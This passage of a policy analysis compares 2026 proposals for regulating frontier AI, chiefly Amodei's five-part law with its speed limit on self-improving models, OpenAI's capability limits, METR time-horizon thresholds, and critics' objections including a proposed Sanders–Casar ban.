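Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his plan hours earlier for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reports that, under the last of these, regulators could block the training or release of models that exceed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards. The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun a voluntary trial with a 14-day wait.

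Unlike OpenAI's plan, Amodei's includes an enforcer. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post does not say who would check that developers follow the rules or what would happen if one did not. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores. At the time of Pachocki's essay, The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to his proposal. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let careful companies proceed without falling behind rivals. That is true if everyone follows the standards, but if they are voluntary, a careless company could gain a lead by ignoring them.

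OpenAI also hasn't given a number for the first limit. Altman concedes in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that this is "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and learning, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is too harsh if the developers agree on a concrete milestone, since a company that hadn't reached it would have to stop. But if they only need to feel more confident, they could loosen the limit whenever a model approached it. Confidence is an especially poor reason to loosen it because a developer can gain confidence without new evidence. The procedure above would require the developer to name, in advance, the test results that justify each increase.

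The LessWrong post on independent evaluation bodies suggests halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The choice of two months is somewhat arbitrary, as the post says, but the rule is clear. Measuring the horizon is the harder problem, because two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, more than 20 times the 16 hours above which METR called its measurements unreliable in May. The post expresses hope that the world has roughly two years to prepare, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to two months of full-time work in only about 15 months.

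In Common Dreams (2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but distrusts Anthropic. He says that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. Bullock suggests testing the company by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

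Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that the blocking power would work even if regulators used it honestly. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become, so case-by-case approval might let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators could respond by treating doubt as a reason to block a model, as Anthropic once did with its own thresholds. But if the tests are as poor as Westover and Sheffield believe, regulators who did this consistently would block nearly every frontier model, and the plan would become the pause that Amodei rejects.

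Zvi supports the audits, but he similarly worries that nothing yet would stop a determined company from gaming its risk reports. Embedded evaluators could help, though he says developers have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Other critics think that any system of thresholds and safeguards is too weak for superintelligence. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. A company that quickly met each safeguard requirement could pass one threshold after another. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring both adequate safeguards and a minimum time between thresholds. The waiting period in Amodei's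 plan partly does this, but it restricts only how developers use a new model to build the next one.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi thinks America's lead over China leaves more room for caution than Amodei allows, and says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects safety efforts to succeed. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. A ban would not end arguments over thresholds, because officials would still need a test for when a system surpasses human abilities, and Congress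 would have to pass another law if the definition proved wrong.
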